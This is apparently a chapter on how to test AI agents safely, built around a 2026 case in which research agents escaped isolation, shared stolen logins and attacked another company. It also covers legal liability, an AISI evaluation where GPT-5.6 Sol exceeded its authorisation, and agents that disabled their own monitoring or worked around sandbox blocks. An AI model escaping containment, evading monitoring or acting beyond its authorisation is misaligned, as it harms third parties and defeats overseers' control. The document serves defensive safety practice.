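| No live internet access | The network settings permit no route out | Whether an agent can find a route that the settings don't show |
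| Central halt | Every research job is connected to the system | Whether output stops within 35 seconds when thousands of agents are running |
| Monitoring | Someone has switched it on for every job | Whether it notices misbehaviour that nobody has described |
| The 30-minute rule | The rule exists and the rota names who is on call | Whether staff follow it at three in the morning |

A careful static review before July would have been worthwhile. Many research jobs used the same login for one internal service, and METR points out that the service was not designed to keep its users apart. A reviewer who asked how supposedly isolated agents might communicate could have found this without running the system, but she would probably not have found the unknown flaws in the service that let agents reach the internet.

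The halt is easier to test than most safeguards. Someone can start a harmless job that sets off the alarm, without warning the staff on call, and time how long the job keeps running. In September, a drill like this might have exposed the faulty automatic stop before a real agent did.

### Who is legally responsible?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI tested its technology without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect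 the public". OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings from May to July make it hard to call the escape a surprise. It is less clear that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on another company, although OpenAI later found that agents in other runs had used strangers' Hugging Face logins in May.

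The suit may hinder testing, because Bonta also cites problems that OpenAI disclosed itself, including agents that disabled their own monitoring. If candid reports become evidence in court, other companies may publish less. METR had a similar worry about its own investigation. It did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and it acknowledges that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A legal duty to report serious incidents would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer avoid trouble by keeping quiet.

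How far the European Commission can take its inquiries into the escapes depends partly on the AI Act's research exemption. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and exempt work must still comply with other EU law. Laws on hacking and data protection can therefore apply whether or not the AI Act does.

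OpenAI can straightforwardly argue that the exemption applies to its internal model, because it was testing the model and did not intend to release it. The main counterargument is that Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. That requirement, and the pre-release tests the Act calls for, would make little sense if the Act exempted everything before release.

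These provisions can be reconciled if the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market and extend back to how it developed and tested that model. On this reading, pre-release tests of a product are covered, but a model that is never released may fall outside the Act however dangerous its tests are. That would be a serious gap, since the internal model was responsible for most of the July attack. The Commission would have a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market, but Greenblatt attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to it.

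The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Unlike a planned trial of a credit agent on real applicants, an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

### Smaller harms

Most tests put fewer people at risk, but they can still do damage, for example by disrupting a live service. In another incident in summer 2026, the security firm Irregular told OpenAI's models to attack a fictional target and said they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had given them access, and the target's invented name was also the address of a real website. A model broke into the real site, according to OpenAI (2026).

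Two static checks would have prevented this: inspecting the network settings before the run, and using only invented addresses ending in ".test", which internet engineers have reserved so that they never belong to a real site. When testing the refund agent with many simultaneous requests, testers should send them to the copy of the shop, or to the live shop only at a quiet hour and in limited numbers.

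Test records can also expose customer data. If the agent reveals a real customer's address during a test, the address will be in the trace, and perhaps also in the report and the slides for the board. Records of a serious failure can contain more sensitive data, such as the other people's login details that the July agents shared on their message board. Besides using fictitious customers, testers can scan traces for passwords before sharing the records, and ask the owners to cancel any passwords found. The contract should also specify when the testers will delete the records.

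A third risk is that people who read about a working attack can use it. The usual precaution is to tell the owner of the faulty product before publishing. OpenAI told the maker of the compromised internal service about one flaw on 6 July, before publishing its technical report in August. Early notice works less well for attacks on a language model, because there may be no lasting fix to wait for. In that case it is better to publish the kind of weakness and how often the attack worked, and to give the exact prompts only to people who can act on them. This makes the result harder for other researchers to check, so at least one independent tester should receive the prompts too.

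Finally, testing may harm the testers. Those who check for violent or sexual material may spend days reading or viewing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that Microsoft's red-teamers can see a great deal of disturbing content, and recommend letting them step away and giving them mental health support. The evidence from content moderation is more worrying. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement does not prove their claim, and the risk to red-teamers may be lower because moderators often see real violence rather than generated images.

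Sensible precautions include limiting daily hours, blurring images by default, and letting people refuse a topic without losing pay. These should cover contractors as well as employees. A judge model can sort the outputs first, but people still have to read the cases it cannot sort reliably, which may be some of the most unpleasant.

### Realism against containment

The more tightly testers isolate a system, the less the test resembles real use. AISI accepted some risk of harm in a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. Real attackers download tools from the internet, so AISI gave the agents live internet access while they attacked simulated networks. It also disabled the models' cyber filters.

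AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised. Seventeen involved another developer's models and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, although the setup did not work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. The instructions had listed the systems that were out of bounds but had not covered how the agents could use the internet. AISI noticed the activity after three days and then contained it within about an hour. Internet access made the test more realistic, but AISI needed clearer limits and faster monitoring.

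Strict isolation also has drawbacks. A stored copy of the web can't show what an agent would do with a live bank account, and its missing pages may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Kitson also reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing requires outside connections.

Isolation can even provoke the behaviour it is meant to contain. In May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach from its sandbox, and it tried at length to get around the block. The July message board also began with an agent whose task had no legitimate solution. Testers should confirm that every task can be completed inside the sandbox, and give the agent a way to report that it is stuck. A simple search for outside links would catch some impossible tasks before anyone runs them.

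Testers can also turn off the safeguards that block a model's actions and keep the ones that monitor it. A filter that stops an attack halfway changes the result of a capability test, but a monitor that only alerts staff mostly doesn't, unless the prospect of being monitored changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI now monitors all training with reinforcement learning and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running them, which seems small compared with the damage an attack on another company could cause.

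A frontier developer can test a model without safeguards in the strictest isolation to measure its full ability, and test the finished product, with safeguards, using live connections and few permissions. Neither test shows what a model without safeguards would do on the open internet, where it could end up if someone stole the weights. Testers should estimate that from the results of both tests, because running the experiment could cause the harm they want to prevent.

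The retailer has an easier choice because it can limit its losses in advance. If the testers connect the agent to a payment account that holds $500 and has no overdraft, the agent can make real payments but can't lose more than $500 from that account.
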